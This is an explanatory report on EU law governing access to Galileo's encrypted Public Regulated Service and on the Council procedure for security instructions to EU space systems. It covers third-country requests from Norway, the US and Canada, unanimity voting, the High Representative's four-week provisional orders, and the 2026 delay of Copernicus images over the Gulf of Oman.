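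British phones still receive Galileo's open signals as they did before Brexit. For the PRS, Britain has the same status as any other non-EU country. It could request user access at any time, but it would have to accept the terms Barnier described, which the British government rejected in 2018.

### The American and Norwegian requests

The United States at first opposed Europe's design for the PRS. In late 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote to his NATO counterparts to object that the planned signal could overlap with a new military GPS signal, in which case American forces could not jam one without harming the other. An agreement in 2004 settled the frequencies and signal designs. The United States later asked for access to the PRS.

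The Pentagon is interested because a receiver that can process the encrypted signals of both Galileo and GPS has more satellites to choose from, and an enemy has to defeat two systems. The EU would gain a powerful user and perhaps some leverage, since its members' armies still rely heavily on GPS. But Europeans built Galileo partly to avoid depending on the Pentagon, and they might hesitate to give it access to the system's most sensitive service.

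Norway has a stronger claim to the Public Regulated Service (PRS) than most countries outside the EU because it takes part in the Galileo programme and hosts ground stations for it on Svalbard in the Arctic and at the Troll base in Antarctica. Hosting stations does not by itself make Norway a PRS participant.

Norway also belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), through which it applies much of EU law without being a member of the Union. The 2011 access Decision has been part of the EEA Agreement since 14 November 2014, according to a factsheet from the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). In a 2015 memorandum to parliament, the British Department for Business, Innovation and Skills said that the common minimum standards would apply only to EEA members that requested access through a third-country negotiation. On this reading, Norway adopted the rules of the PRS but, unlike EU members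 such as Denmark and Sweden, still had to negotiate for the signal.

Both countries have had agreements with the EU on classified information since the 2000s, so each needs only the PRS agreement. Neither request appears to have produced one, more than a decade after the Decision made it possible. This may be partly because the service was not yet running. Governments had little reason to hurry negotiations over a signal they could not use, and the Commission could hardly describe the conditions of access while the operating rules for EU member states were still in draft.

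### Does Canada's deal include the PRS?

Canada is the latest country to start talks. *Canada-EU summit opens talks on Galileo and IRIS² access* (Boucher, 2026) reports that Canada and the EU announced negotiations on Canadian access to Galileo at their summit in Montreal on 30 October 2026. They also announced exploratory talks about IRIS², the EU's planned constellation for secure communications. Mélanie Joly, Canada's industry minister, and Commissioner Kubilius signed space cooperation arrangements the same day.

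The plan had leaked two weeks earlier. CityNews' *AI, resources and water bombers* (2026) describes a draft dated 22 September with plans for Canada to "join in" Galileo and for Canadian companies to get access to European cloud and AI contracts. Canada and the European Union's *Joint Statement* (2026) presents the summit as the start of an "Alliance for the Future" and lists space security among the areas where the partners will cooperate more closely.

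"Access to Galileo" could mean several things. Anyone can already use the open signals and the High Accuracy Service for free, which suggests that the negotiations may concern the encrypted signal. A Tech Times article published on the day of the summit reported that the talks would cover Galileo's services "including the Public Regulated Service".

The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, an American group that campaigns for alternatives to GPS, reproduced the start of the article and added a correction. In RNTF's *Canada Opens Formal Talks on Galileo Access* (2026), an unnamed Canadian colleague, whom the editor calls authoritative, says this is a project in geodesy, the precise measurement of the Earth's shape and positions on it, and not a PRS collaboration. According to the colleague, the project would improve Galileo's performance in Canada, including its High Accuracy Service,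 and includes an agreement with ESA to install Galileo stations there.

Neither account is decisive. The Tech Times article is specific, but it calls Joly the foreign minister. Anita Anand held that post when Canada signed an agreement with ESA that April, and Boucher identifies Joly as industry minister. The correction comes from someone whose name is not public, but it explains what Canada could be negotiating other than access to the encrypted signal. A country does not need permission to receive Galileo, but it does need an agreement to host part of the system. Public evidence indicates that Canada has begun talks about Galileo, but nobody has officially confirmed that they include the PRS.

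Tech Times explains Canada's need by citing Canadian military findings that GPS positions in the high Arctic can be wrong by as much as a kilometre, and attributes the errors to satellites sitting low in the sky. If that is the cause, adding Galileo's open signals to GPS would help as much as adding the encrypted signal, the PRS, because either would give the receiver more satellites to use. Canada's forces would need the PRS for a different problem, an opponent who jams or forges the open signals.

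If Canada does want the PRS, it already has part of what Article 3(5) requires, because it signed an agreement on classified information with the EU in 2017. Canada also signed a security of information agreement with ESA in April 2026, but that one does not count towards PRS access because ESA is a separate organisation from the EU. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Canada and European Space Agency sign General Security of Information Agreement* (2026) presents the ESA agreement as a way for Canadian companies to win more sensitive ESA contracts.

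Commission President von der Leyen proposed in September that Canada become the EU's first "associate member". The 2011 access Decision has no category between member states and third countries, so Canada would still need both agreements unless Parliament and the Council amended the Decision.

### Why satellite communications are easier to join

The EU has been much quicker to give non-EU countries access to its government communications satellites than to Galileo's encrypted signal. According to The Brussels Times, Norway and Iceland signed an agreement in March 2026 to join GOVSATCOM and IRIS². GOVSATCOM has pooled satellite capacity for government users since January 2026, and IRIS² will add the EU's own constellation. The agreement gives Norwegian and Icelandic authorities secure connections for tasks such as crisis management and disaster response, including in remote areas with little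 infrastructure. Ukraine is also negotiating to join.

Norway obtained a place in a secure EU satellite communications service within months of its start, while its request for the PRS had been pending for years. The difference is partly political. Satellite communications became urgent after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and countries that join bring money and customers to an expensive programme.

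For technical reasons, admitting another country to the PRS also exposes existing users more than admitting it to GOVSATCOM does. A communications network such as GOVSATCOM can give each connection its own keys and each country a share of the capacity. If an attacker captures an Icelandic terminal, the operator can disconnect it, and messages between two French ministries remain protected by keys the terminal never held. An attacker who captured a PRS secret could threaten every user until the GSMC replaced it.

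Communications capacity is also easier to share than a navigation signal, because the operator can see how much each country uses and charge for it. Broadcasting the navigation signal costs the same however many armies use it. The EU has less to gain financially from another PRS user, so it has to be persuaded by the military or diplomatic benefit.

### Third countries and threats to the system

If Galileo comes under threat, Council Decision (CFSP) 2021/698 (the 2021 Council Decision) allows the Council, or in an emergency the High Representative, to issue instructions to the operators of EU space systems. This power matters to countries that use the PRS or host a Galileo station. For example, an instruction could change a service that a non-EU army was using at the time.

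Under Article 6 of the 2021 Council Decision, the High Representative may conclude administrative arrangements with countries outside the EU to cooperate in dealing with threats. The Council must approve the arrangements unanimously, and they must be consistent with the EU's existing international agreements, including those on PRS access.

An administrative arrangement is a working-level document, less formal than a treaty. It could name round-the-clock contact points, commit a country to report jamming its forces detect, or provide for a warning before the operator alters a signal. An hour's notice of such a change could matter a good deal to a Norwegian frigate in the Barents Sea.

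The EU may need such arrangements as much as its partners do. It can order a contractor in Italy to act, but a Galileo station on Svalbard is on Norwegian territory, outside the EU. If an instruction required staff there to shut down equipment or admit a security team, the EU would depend on what Norway had already agreed to.

Article 6 gives a third country no vote. It can give and receive warnings, and perhaps ask for a delay, but the governments in the Council decide on the instruction. An arrangement on threats also requires unanimity. If a qualified majority can approve a PRS agreement, a country might gain the signal over one member state's objections, and the same state could then block its arrangement on threats. The country's forces would be using the PRS with no agreed channel for learning that the Council was about to change it.

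## How the Council issues instructions

The governments of the EU's member states can order EUSPA to change, restrict or stop a Galileo service when security is at stake. They decide in the Council, where a single government can block the order by voting against it. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2021/698* (2021) sets out the ordinary procedure in its first three articles. If the Council cannot act soon enough, the High Representative may issue a provisional instruction.

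### Danger from Galileo and danger to Galileo

Article 1 allows an instruction on two grounds. One is a threat to the security of the Union or a member state, or serious harm to their essential interests, arising from Galileo's "deployment, operation or use". For example, hostile drones might use Galileo's open signals to navigate towards a Baltic port. The threat would then come from the system's use, even though the satellites were working normally. In principle, the Council could order EUSPA to degrade the open signals until the attack is over. That would be drastic, because each satellite's signal reaches more than a third of the Earth's surface, and the change would affect ships, phones and banks far from the Baltic. Jamming the signals around the port would do much less damage.

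The other ground is a threat to the operation of Galileo or to one of its services, such as an intruder in the control centre at Fucino or sabotage at a ground station. On this ground, the Council does not have to find that anyone's essential interests would suffer. Theft of a PRS secret fits both grounds, because the thief could use the encrypted signal against European forces and also broadcast counterfeits of it.

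The Decision refers to each system's security documents instead of listing threats itself. These documents describe the general threats the system must withstand and include a register of its risks. The EU does not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell which events officials have prepared for.

### From a report to a proposal

Under Article 2, the member states, the Commission, EUSPA and any other body appointed to monitor the security of an EU space system must immediately tell the High Representative about a threat. Each must pass on everything "which they consider relevant", so a government with a secret source decides how much to reveal. Countries outside the EU may also report threats but are not required to.

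The High Representative must then immediately inform the Council of the threat and its possible effects on the Union's security and the service. Governments therefore learn of the threat before they see any draft order.

Under Article 3, the High Representative drafts the order, and EUSPA and the Commission advise her on its likely wider effects on the EU's space systems. For example, if she wanted the GSMC to replace every PRS key at once, EUSPA could warn her that ships at sea might lose the signal until their national authorities supplied new keys. She can disregard their advice. Her proposal must include an impact assessment, but the Decision does not specify what the assessment must cover.

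The proposal usually goes next to the Political and Security Committee, where ambassadors from the 27 states meet in Brussels, normally twice a week, to prepare foreign policy decisions. The committee gives the Council an opinion "as appropriate", so the Council can act without one. Discussing the proposal there lets governments raise objections while the text is still easy to change.

Under Article 3, the Council can vote on an instruction only if the High Representative proposes one. If she does not, a member state can still force a discussion by asking for a rapid decision, because the EU treaties then require her to call an extraordinary Council meeting within 48 hours, or sooner in an emergency. The treaties also let any government submit its own foreign policy proposals, but it is unsettled whether the Council could adopt an instruction on that basis without a proposal from her.

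If the Council agrees, its instruction goes to EUSPA, which runs the GSMC. EUSPA's executive director is responsible for making sure the agency can respond.

### What unanimity means with 27 governments

The High Representative chairs the meetings of foreign ministers but has no vote. Each of the 27 ministers has one vote, and a single vote against defeats an instruction, whatever the size of the minister's country.

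Under the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an abstention, unlike a vote against, does not prevent a unanimous decision, so an instruction can pass with 20 votes in favour and seven abstentions. A government that dislikes an instruction but does not want to be blamed for blocking it can therefore abstain, but it is still bound by the decision.

Article 31 of the Treaty on European Union also allows what is often called constructive abstention. A government that abstains and makes a formal declaration does not have to apply the decision, but it must accept that the decision commits the Union and must not do anything likely to obstruct it. Cyprus was the first to use this option, in 2008, when the EU sent a police and justice mission to Kosovo, whose independence Cyprus does not recognise.

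The treaty limits how far governments can go in this direction. If *n* states abstain with a declaration and together contain a share *p* of the EU's population, the decision fails when

n ≥ 27/3 = 9 and p ≥ 1/3

Both conditions have to hold. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants, so the abstaining states would need at least 150 million between them. The table is for a vote in which no state votes against.

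| States that abstain with a declaration | Number of states | Approximate share of population | Does the instruction pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight largest | 8 | 77% | Yes |
| The nine smallest | 9 | 4% | Yes |
| Germany, France and the seven smallest | 9 | 36% | No |

The limit is unlikely to decide a vote on Galileo. If governments representing a third of the EU's population strongly opposed an instruction, any one of them could veto it. The limit matters only when many governments are uneasy but none wants to veto the instruction.

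An abstaining state's declaration also has less effect here than it does for a mission like the one in Kosovo, where the state can keep its police officers at home. When EUSPA carries out an instruction on Galileo, the satellites change their signals for everyone. The abstaining state could at most stay out of the supporting work that the Decision assigns to national governments.

The treaty allows some decisions that implement an earlier foreign policy decision to be adopted by qualified majority, meaning at least 15 states with 65% of the population. However, the 2021 Council Decision expressly requires unanimity for instructions.

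The argument for unanimity is that an order to degrade Galileo harms the economies of all 27 member states, and no government wants to be outvoted on an order that could disrupt its air traffic or navy. The argument against it is that an adversary can block an instruction by winning over or intimidating a single government. Which argument is stronger depends on what happens when the Council cannot agree. Under unanimity, Galileo then carries on as before, which is safer in most disputes but worse when an adversary is using the signal or has already broken into the system.

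### An instruction against a member state

The European Parliament and Council's 2011 access Decision gives every member state a right to "unlimited and uninterrupted" PRS access. Under Article 10, however, the Decision applies "without prejudice" to measures under the Council's security powers. If PRS secrets kept leaking from one member state and the other 26 wanted the GSMC to stop supplying that state with keys, an instruction restricting its access would therefore override the right.

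Article 10 still defines those powers by an outdated reference to Joint Action 2004/552/CFSP, which the Council replaced in 2014 and again in 2021. Acts that replace older ones often include a sentence redirecting old references to the new text, but neither the 2014 nor the 2021 act does. A state contesting an instruction could therefore argue that Article 10 no longer protects the Council's powers. The argument is weak, since the 2014 preamble refers to the Joint Action "as replaced by this Decision" and Parliament clearly meant to keep those powers intact. Parliament and the Council could remove the doubt by updating the reference.

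The more serious obstacle is that the leaking state votes on the instruction. The treaties exclude a member from the vote when the Council considers suspending its rights for breaching the EU's basic values, but neither they nor the 2021 Council Decision exclude the leaking state from votes on instructions.

A state that has only been careless with secrets might well agree to a suspension, since its soldiers depend on the signal and it could bargain for a date on which its keys would return. A government that was deliberately passing on secrets would vote no, which would end the ordinary procedure. The High Representative could still restrict its access for up to four weeks by a provisional instruction, which needs no vote.

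If the state abstained with a declaration, hoping to let the order pass without being bound by it, it would still lose the signal. The GSMC can withhold keys without the state's help, and the state would have promised not to obstruct the decision.

The veto lets a state block an instruction that would cut off its access, but not a change to the law that gives it the right to access. The 2011 access Decision is ordinary legislation, so Parliament and a qualified majority of governments could amend it, on a proposal from the Commission, to allow a state that betrays PRS secrets to be cut off, even if that state voted against the amendment. This would be too slow in a crisis, since the original Decision took about a year to pass even without much controversy.

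The state would have little chance in court because the EU's judges have almost no power to review foreign policy decisions. But they can check whether the Council has used its foreign policy powers to do something that belongs to ordinary law. A suspension that lasted until a leak was closed would probably pass that test. A permanent exclusion would look more like amending the 2011 access Decision without Parliament, and the judges might annul it.

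### The American agreement and the 2004 Joint Action

The Council of the European Union first gave itself the power to issue instructions in *Council Joint Action 2004/552/CFSP*, dated 12 July 2004. Sixteen days earlier, at a summit in Ireland, the EU and the United States had signed an agreement on how GPS and Galileo would share the radio spectrum.

The agreement settled the Pentagon's objection that the two encrypted signals would overlap. In the band they share, the civil signals sit at the centre. The new American signal is strongest about 10 MHz to either side of the centre, and the PRS is strongest about 15 MHz to either side. The edges of the two encrypted signals still overlap a little, but the Americans and the Europeans can each jam the civil signals and keep most of their own encrypted signal.

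Such a design is useful only if someone has the authority to decide when to jam or alter a signal. The United States had a military chain of command for GPS, but Galileo was a civilian project with no equivalent. Diplomats from the member states settled the text of the Joint Action on 25 May, a month before the agreement with the United States was signed, so it was probably not a response to the agreement itself. They may have had the American talks in mind, since these had already produced the main compromises.

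The Council explained its role in terms of money and management. According to a note from May 2004, published by Times Higher Education (2004), the Commission wanted a private consortium to run Galileo under the supervision of a public authority, and the Council should decide on the measures needed when the system's operation affected security. Otherwise, a company that earned its income from navigation services might have refused to degrade them or asked for compensation first.

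A regulation from the same summer created the public authority and required it to make the company comply with the Council's instructions. Its article headed *Aspects relating to the security of the European Union* left the division of responsibilities to the Joint Action, including in cases too urgent to wait. Ordinary and emergency powers have therefore both existed from the start.

The consortium never took over. Talks with the companies collapsed in 2007, and the EU paid for Galileo out of its own budget.

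### How the rules changed in 2014, 2021 and 2023

By 2014 the satellites were being launched and the Joint Action described an arrangement that no longer existed. *Council Decision 2014/496/CFSP* (2014) replaced it and made the European GNSS Agency, EUSPA's predecessor, the recipient of instructions. It also adjusted the High Representative's role. In 2004 the High Representative was also the Council's secretary-general, and so the governments' own senior official. The Treaty of Lisbon split the two jobs in 2009, and since then the High Representative has been a vice-president of the Commission and has chaired the foreign ministers' meetings.

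The 2021 Council Decision kept the unanimity requirement and the High Representative's exclusive right to propose instructions. Most of its changes concern the steps before the vote.

| Point | 2014 Decision | 2021 Council Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Satellite navigation | All five parts of the EU Space Programme, where a committee of member states has found them security-sensitive |
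| Who receives the first report of a threat | The Council and the High Representative | The High Representative, who informs the Council |
| Who receives advice on the effects of an instruction | The Council | The High Representative |
| Impact assessment | None required | Part of every proposal |
| Who receives the instruction | The European GNSS Agency | EUSPA or another body that monitors a system's security |
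| When the Council must review the rules | Within three years, at a state's request, or after any instruction | Within three years or at a state's request |

The five parts of the programme are Galileo, the regional navigation system EGNOS, the Earth observation system Copernicus, the tracking of objects and hazards in space, and the government communications service GOVSATCOM.

Under the 2021 rules, information and advice go through the High Representative's office first. This should produce better drafts, because EUSPA can point out a mistake before 27 governments debate it. But the Council no longer has a right to EUSPA's advice in its original form. Instead, it gets the impact assessment, which the person proposing the order has prepared. A sceptical minister can ask EUSPA questions, but the Decision does not require EUSPA to answer the Council directly.

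The Council also rewrote the definition of a threat. The 2014 text treated a threat to Galileo as one possible cause of harm to the Union, so a lawyer could have argued that an attack on the system justified an instruction only if it also endangered Europe's security or essential interests. The 2021 text rules out that argument by making threats to the system a separate ground for an instruction.

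Dropping the review after each instruction removed a useful check. Under the 2014 Decision, governments would have had to review how the rules had worked after the first real use of the power. Now they do so only when the three-year deadline falls due or one of them asks.

The latest amendment to the 2021 Council Decision added the planned IRIS² communications satellite programme to its scope and left the voting rules and procedure unchanged. The European External Action Service's *Proposal of the High Representative of the Union* (2022) went to the Council in July 2022. The governments adopted the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2023/598* (2023) on 14 March 2023, one day before the date of the regulation that set up the programme.

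The Swedish finance minister, Elisabeth Svantesson, signed it for the Council, since any group of ministers can formally adopt a text that ambassadors have already agreed on. Most of the negotiation over an ordinary instruction would also take place below ministerial level.

SpaceRISE, a consortium of satellite companies, holds a concession to build and run IRIS². An instruction on IRIS² may therefore have to reach a private operator with its own customers, which is the situation for which the Council wrote the 2004 text.

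### When member states own the equipment

Galileo belongs to the EU, but other parts of the EU space programme depend on equipment owned by national governments or companies. The EU's service for tracking satellites and debris uses the member states' radars and telescopes, some of which their armed forces run. GOVSATCOM pools capacity from satellites that states or companies own. The European Commission's *European Union Space Strategy for Security and Defence* (2023) also distinguishes the EU-owned Galileo and Copernicus from national assets, some of which serve defence.

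Article 1(2) of the 2021 Council Decision requires whoever applies the Decision to take "due account" of how the parts of the programme differ, in particular of the member states' authority and control over their own sensors and systems. The provision does not exempt national equipment from instructions or explain how far an instruction can reach.

It is fairly clear that the Council could order EUSPA to disconnect a user from GOVSATCOM's shared service, which the EU runs, but not to turn an Italian military satellite or switch off a French radar, which EUSPA does not control. The Italian or French government would have to give those orders. Article 8 requires each state to take the measures needed in its own area of responsibility and to name a contact point for emergencies, so the Council can reach national equipment only through the government that owns it.

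This looser form of command is worth accepting because the treaties leave national security to the member states, and a state that lost control of a radar by sharing its data would probably stop sharing.

A state therefore has more power over an instruction that affects its own radar than over one that affects Galileo. It can vote against a Galileo instruction, but once the Council has agreed, EUSPA can act without that state. If the instruction concerns a national radar, the government can vote for it and still decide how quickly and how fully to comply.

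### The overdue review

The 2021 Council Decision entered into force on 12 May 2021, so the Council had to review it by 12 May 2024. There is no public sign that it did so. Governments may have discussed the rules privately and decided to leave them unchanged, which the Decision would have allowed.

In early 2026, the High Representative proposed replacing the Decision with a new one on an "EU Space Threat Response Architecture", a label that officials already used for the existing arrangement. The Austrian parliament, which receives Council papers from its government, lists the stages of the proposal in its public register. In March, Austria and other states commented on the Council of the European Union's *Draft PMG Recommendations on the Proposal from the High Representative* (2026). A working party on space took up the proposal in April. The Politico-Military Group (PMG), a committee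 of national officials, completed its recommendations on 4 June.

The foreign policy lawyers of the member states then started work on the wording. The register lists the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise proposal for a Council Decision* (2026), dated 1 July, and three revisions, the last from 31 August. Four drafts in two months suggest that the governments disagreed about something, but the Council restricts access to the texts. By mid-November 2026 the register listed no adopted decision.

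The new Decision could abolish the veto only if every government agreed, because the Council would have to adopt it unanimously too. The governments could more easily agree on changes such as clearer deadlines, wider duties to share information or better links with national military operators.

### The one instruction that became public

No instruction about Galileo has ever become public. The only text that shows the procedure in use concerns Copernicus, whose Sentinel satellites take images of the Earth that anyone can normally download within hours.

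On 26 May 2026 the United States asked the High Representative, Kaja Kallas, to delay the release of images from part of the Gulf of Oman by 24 hours. The request covered Sentinel-1, whose radar can detect ships at night and through cloud, and the optical satellites of Sentinel-2. The Political and Security Committee supported it on 10 June. The Straits Times' *EU grants US request to delay release of satellite images over Gulf* reported that the United States resumed its attacks on Iran on 7 July. The Council adopted the instruction on 13 July. The foreign ministers of all 27 states approved it, according to LB.ua's *ЄС затримує оприлюднення супутникових знімків Близького Сходу* (2026), relaying a Euractiv report.

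The ordinary procedure had taken 48 days for a modest request to which no government is known to have objected. The Council might have acted faster if governments had been dealing with an attack on their own systems, or if the fighting had not paused for part of that time. Even so, the delay shows why the preamble to the 2021 Council Decision relies on the High Representative for threats that require a decision within hours.

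The Council of the European Union's *Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), the Spanish version of the instruction, has two pages and an annex. The annex gives the coordinates of five points enclosing roughly 100,000 square kilometres of sea, about the size of Iceland. The instruction has no end date. The Council argued that the delay was necessary to stop other states or armed groups from using the images in ways that threatened the interests of the Union, its member states or their allies.

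The Council went beyond the wording of its own procedure in two respects. First, Article 1 of the 2021 Council Decision covers the security and essential interests of the Union and its member states, and does not mention allies. The Council also claimed that European interests were in danger, but the request had come from Washington, which feared for its own operations. Second, Article 3 provides for instructions to EUSPA or a security monitoring body, but the Council sent this one to the Commission.

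Addressing the instruction to the Commission makes sense, because the Commission has overall responsibility for the space programme and EUSPA does not distribute Sentinel images. The Council could do this because it based the instruction directly on the EU treaty as well as on the 2021 procedure. In effect, the procedure organises a power that the governments already hold, and they can adapt it when all 27 agree. They would have less reason to adapt it for Galileo, since EUSPA already runs the centre that has to act.

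The delay had a commercial cost, which an impact assessment should identify. American companies had already restricted their images of the region, partly at their government's request, and European firms were winning customers among energy traders, insurers and shipping companies. Antena 3's *UE întârzie, la cererea SUA, publicarea imaginilor din Golful Oman* quotes the head of the French company Kayrros, who had praised Copernicus in May for continuing without restriction. The Commission called the delay a technical measure and common practice among satellite operators. Nobody has published the High Representative's assessment, so it is unclear whether she warned ministers about the effect on these firms.

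Two weeks later the text disappeared from the official record. The Council of the European Union's *Corrección de errores de la Decisión (PESC) 2026/1716 del Consejo* (2026), dated 29 July, is a single sentence declaring the publication null and void. It cancels only the publication, although press reports took it to mean that the Council had withdrawn the decision. Under the treaties, a decision addressed to a particular body takes effect when that body receives it, so the delay could have continued after the Council made the text unofficial.

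Later reporting fits that reading. In October, *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank* (Williams, 2026), an analysis for the investigative group Bellingcat, found the same 24-hour delay in places that the July text did not cover. *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (Noovo Info, 2026), an Agence France-Presse report, dates the start of the delays around Gaza to March, before the American request. It adds that, according to Bellingcat, delays were still affecting the eastern Mediterranean, the Red Sea, the Gulf of Aden and the Gulf of Oman.

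An EU spokeswoman confirmed on 5 November that restrictive measures were in place to protect European interests, but would not name the areas. She said the procedures were not public unless the Council decided otherwise. It is therefore unclear who ordered the earlier delays. The Council may have issued instructions that it never published, or the Commission may have used the security exceptions in Copernicus's own data policy, which do not require a vote by 27 governments.

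Bellingcat could find the delays because Copernicus images are public and anyone can compare when a satellite passed with when its picture appeared. An instruction to degrade Galileo's open signals would be even easier to detect, since scientific stations around the world monitor them continuously. A change to one state's PRS keys would not be publicly visible. The state's own authority, EUSPA and the governments that had voted for the change would know about it, but each would have reasons not to disclose it.

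## How the High Representative can act before the Council

Article 4 of the 2021 Council Decision lets the High Representative give EUSPA an order herself when a threat is too urgent to wait for the Council. The 27 governments decide afterwards whether to keep the order, which lasts four weeks at most. The Council took 48 days to delay the release of some satellite images of the Gulf of Oman, but an intruder in Galileo's control centre could do serious harm in one night. In the preamble, the Council justifies the power by noting that decisions may be needed "within a few hours of receipt of information concerning a threat".

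The governments adopted a successor to the 2021 Council Decision in September 2026. The Council of the EU's announcement, *Council strengthens EU space threat response architecture* (2026), is dated 28 September, though the Austrian parliament's register still listed only drafts in mid-November. According to The Brussels Times' *EU expands space threat response to guard member states from rising risks*, the new decision also lets the High Representative act before the Council and sets a four-week limit, though this limit seems to work differently from the one in the 2021 decision. The new power closely follows Article 4 of that decision, so this section starts with the older text.

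### When she may act alone

Article 4 of the 2021 Council Decision lets the High Representative act before the Council on two conditions. The danger must be one the Decision covers, meaning a threat to an EU space system or arising from one, and the situation must be too urgent to wait for the Council's decision. The High Representative judges both points herself, and the article does not define urgency in hours or days.

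The preamble describes the High Representative's power to act before the Council as one for circumstances that "do not allow for the Council to take a decision". This favours a strict reading, under which she may act only when the governments cannot decide in time, over a looser one that would let her act whenever a quick order would work better. Calling an extraordinary meeting of ministers can take up to 48 hours. On the strict reading, she could therefore act against a forged signal that is steering ships towards rocks tonight, but not against a leak that officials expect to become dangerous next month.

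The Council's decision on the American request over the Gulf of Oman mentions no provisional instruction. If the High Representative had issued one on the day of the request, its four weeks would have ended 20 days before the Council decided.

The urgent route also leaves out the preparatory steps. Instructions that the High Representative proposes to the Council under Article 3 require an impact assessment and advice from EUSPA and the Commission, but an order under Article 4 does not. She could lawfully issue one without consulting EUSPA first, though that would be rash.

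The only limit on the content of the order is that it must be "necessary". In principle, the High Representative could degrade the open signals that billions of phones use. For up to four weeks, she would hold a power that normally requires the agreement of 27 governments.

Provisional orders can also have permanent effects. The Council can end an order to degrade the signal, but it cannot undo a collision that happened in the meantime or win back a port operator that has switched its equipment to another system. That is a reason to choose the mildest order that will hold off the threat until ministers meet.

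### If she cannot be reached

The High Representative travels often, so Article 4 lets her direct the Secretary-General of the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, to issue the order on her behalf. The 2014 version also let her direct any of the deputy secretaries-general to do so. Narrowing the choice to one person makes it easier for EUSPA to tell whether an order is genuine, but leaves fewer alternatives if she and the Secretary-General are both out of contact.

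It is unclear whether the High Representative must approve each order or can give the Secretary-General a standing direction in advance. The article allows her to direct the Secretary-General to issue "such instructions", which could mean a particular order she has decided on or any order of that type. If it means a particular order and she is unconscious, nobody has the power to act until the Council meets.

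The EEAS keeps duty officers on call around the clock under its special envoy for space. They can receive the first alert and draft an instruction, but Article 4 gives them no authority to issue it.

### What she must do afterwards

The High Representative must inform the Council and the Commission "immediately" of any order. The article does not specify what she has to tell them, so she could send only the text of the order or include a full account of the evidence. It also does not require her to publish anything or to inform the European Parliament.

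The Council must then confirm, modify or revoke the order as soon as possible. Meanwhile, the High Representative must keep it under constant review, amend it where appropriate and revoke it once immediate action is no longer required. She needs nobody's consent to amend or revoke it, so she can end it quickly, whereas the governments might argue over it for weeks.

The order expires when the Council decides or, if it does not decide, four weeks after she issued it.

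### An invented example: a stolen PRS receiver

EU officials have practised the procedure. CDE Almería's *EU tests its response mechanism to space threats* describes a 2023 exercise that began with a cyber-security incident affecting Galileo and included a discussion in the Political and Security Committee. The GSMC was among the participants in another exercise, held from 4 to 13 March 2024, in which an imaginary attacker targeted EU space services, according to the EEAS's *Space* (2024).

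The case below is invented and does not come from either exercise. State A has lost a PRS receiver. State B is a neighbour whose navy uses the signal.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0, 02:10 | The GSMC learns that State B's frigates are accepting counterfeit PRS signals, so somebody must hold a current secret. State A reported a missing receiver the day before. |
| Day 0, 02:40 | EUSPA alerts the EEAS duty officer, who wakes the High Representative. State B sends her its own findings. |
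| Day 0, 03:30 | EUSPA advises her by telephone to have the GSMC replace the keys and withhold the new ones from State A until its authority has accounted for every receiver. |
| Day 0, 04:15 | She gives EUSPA that order as a provisional instruction. |
| Day 0, 04:30 | She informs the Council and the Commission. |
| Day 1 | Ambassadors question her officials. State A complains that its whole navy has lost the signal over one receiver. |
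| Day 2 | Foreign ministers meet and postpone a decision until they know more. |
| Day 9 | State A has checked most of its receivers. The High Representative amends the order so that its sea rescue service gets keys again. |
| Day 21 | Foreign ministers meet to decide. |
| Day 28 | The order expires if nobody has ended it sooner. |

If the Council confirms the order on day 21, its instruction replaces the High Representative's. The Council's decision should set out the order in full, because under Article 4 her instruction expires "upon a decision by the Council", and a one-line confirmation could leave EUSPA unsure whether any order was still in force. The Council does not have to set an end date, and it set none for the Gulf of Oman images.

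The governments might instead modify the High Representative's order, for example by giving State A's navy its keys back and excluding only the user group that contained the missing receiver. Article 3 requires a proposal from her for an ordinary instruction, but Article 4 does not require one for this change, so the governments could arguably make it against her advice.

If the Council revokes the instruction, the Galileo Security Monitoring Centre (GSMC) has to supply State A again. Everyone keeps the new keys, since going back to the old ones would help whoever stole them.

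If the Council cannot agree, the High Representative's order continues for another week, during which she can still amend or revoke it. When the order lapses, EUSPA loses its authority to withhold the keys, and State A regains the "unlimited and uninterrupted" access that the 2011 access Decision gives it, even if the receiver is still missing. State A's own authority could shut out the missing receiver's group, but no one in Brussels could make it do so quickly.

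### Which votes the Council needs

Article 3 requires unanimity for an ordinary instruction. Article 4 does not specify how the Council votes when it confirms, modifies or revokes a provisional instruction. The wording supports two readings, and no judgment appears to have settled the question.

Unanimity probably applies here too, because it is the treaties' general rule for foreign policy and any exception would normally have to be explicit. Article 4 also describes the urgent order as one issued before the Council has decided "under Article 3(1)", which suggests that the later vote is the Article 3 decision, taken late.

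One argument for a qualified majority is that the Council wrote "acting unanimously" in the articles on ordinary instructions and on arrangements with third countries but left it out of Article 4. A government could also argue that a vote on a provisional instruction implements the 2021 Council Decision and so falls under the treaties' exception for implementing decisions. The usual qualified majority would be enough if the High Representative proposed the outcome. Otherwise, the vote would need 20 states with 65% of the EU's population.

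This second reading would let the High Representative get around the veto. She could declare a matter urgent, issue an order that one government opposed, and have a majority confirm it indefinitely. The 27 governments are unlikely to have agreed to that by leaving out two words. The treaties would also limit this power, because they exclude decisions with defence implications from majority voting and let a government stop a vote for vital reasons of national policy.

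### How deadlock works under unanimity

In the ordinary procedure, one government can keep Galileo running as normal by vetoing an instruction, but once the High Representative has issued a provisional instruction, one government can keep it in force by vetoing its revocation in the Council, even if the other 26 want to end it. In the example, State A can block confirmation but State B can block revocation, so the instruction stands until day 28.

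The expiry date changes what each side can gain by waiting. On day 3, State B has what it wants and little reason to compromise, while State A's navy goes without the signal. By day 25, State B needs State A's vote to keep any restriction at all, and State A can ask for something in return, such as a fixed date for getting its keys back. But State A also has a reason to settle, because its partners may refuse to trust it with other secrets if it just waits for the restriction to expire. The deadline is a fair way to get 27 governments to negotiate because it hurts both sides somewhat.

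It works less well against a government acting in bad faith. If State A were selling PRS secrets, it would vote against confirmation and recover its access on day 28, even if the other 26 member states objected. Four weeks is long enough to replace keys, investigate a theft or repair a control centre, but not to change a hostile government's policy, which Article 4 was not designed to do.

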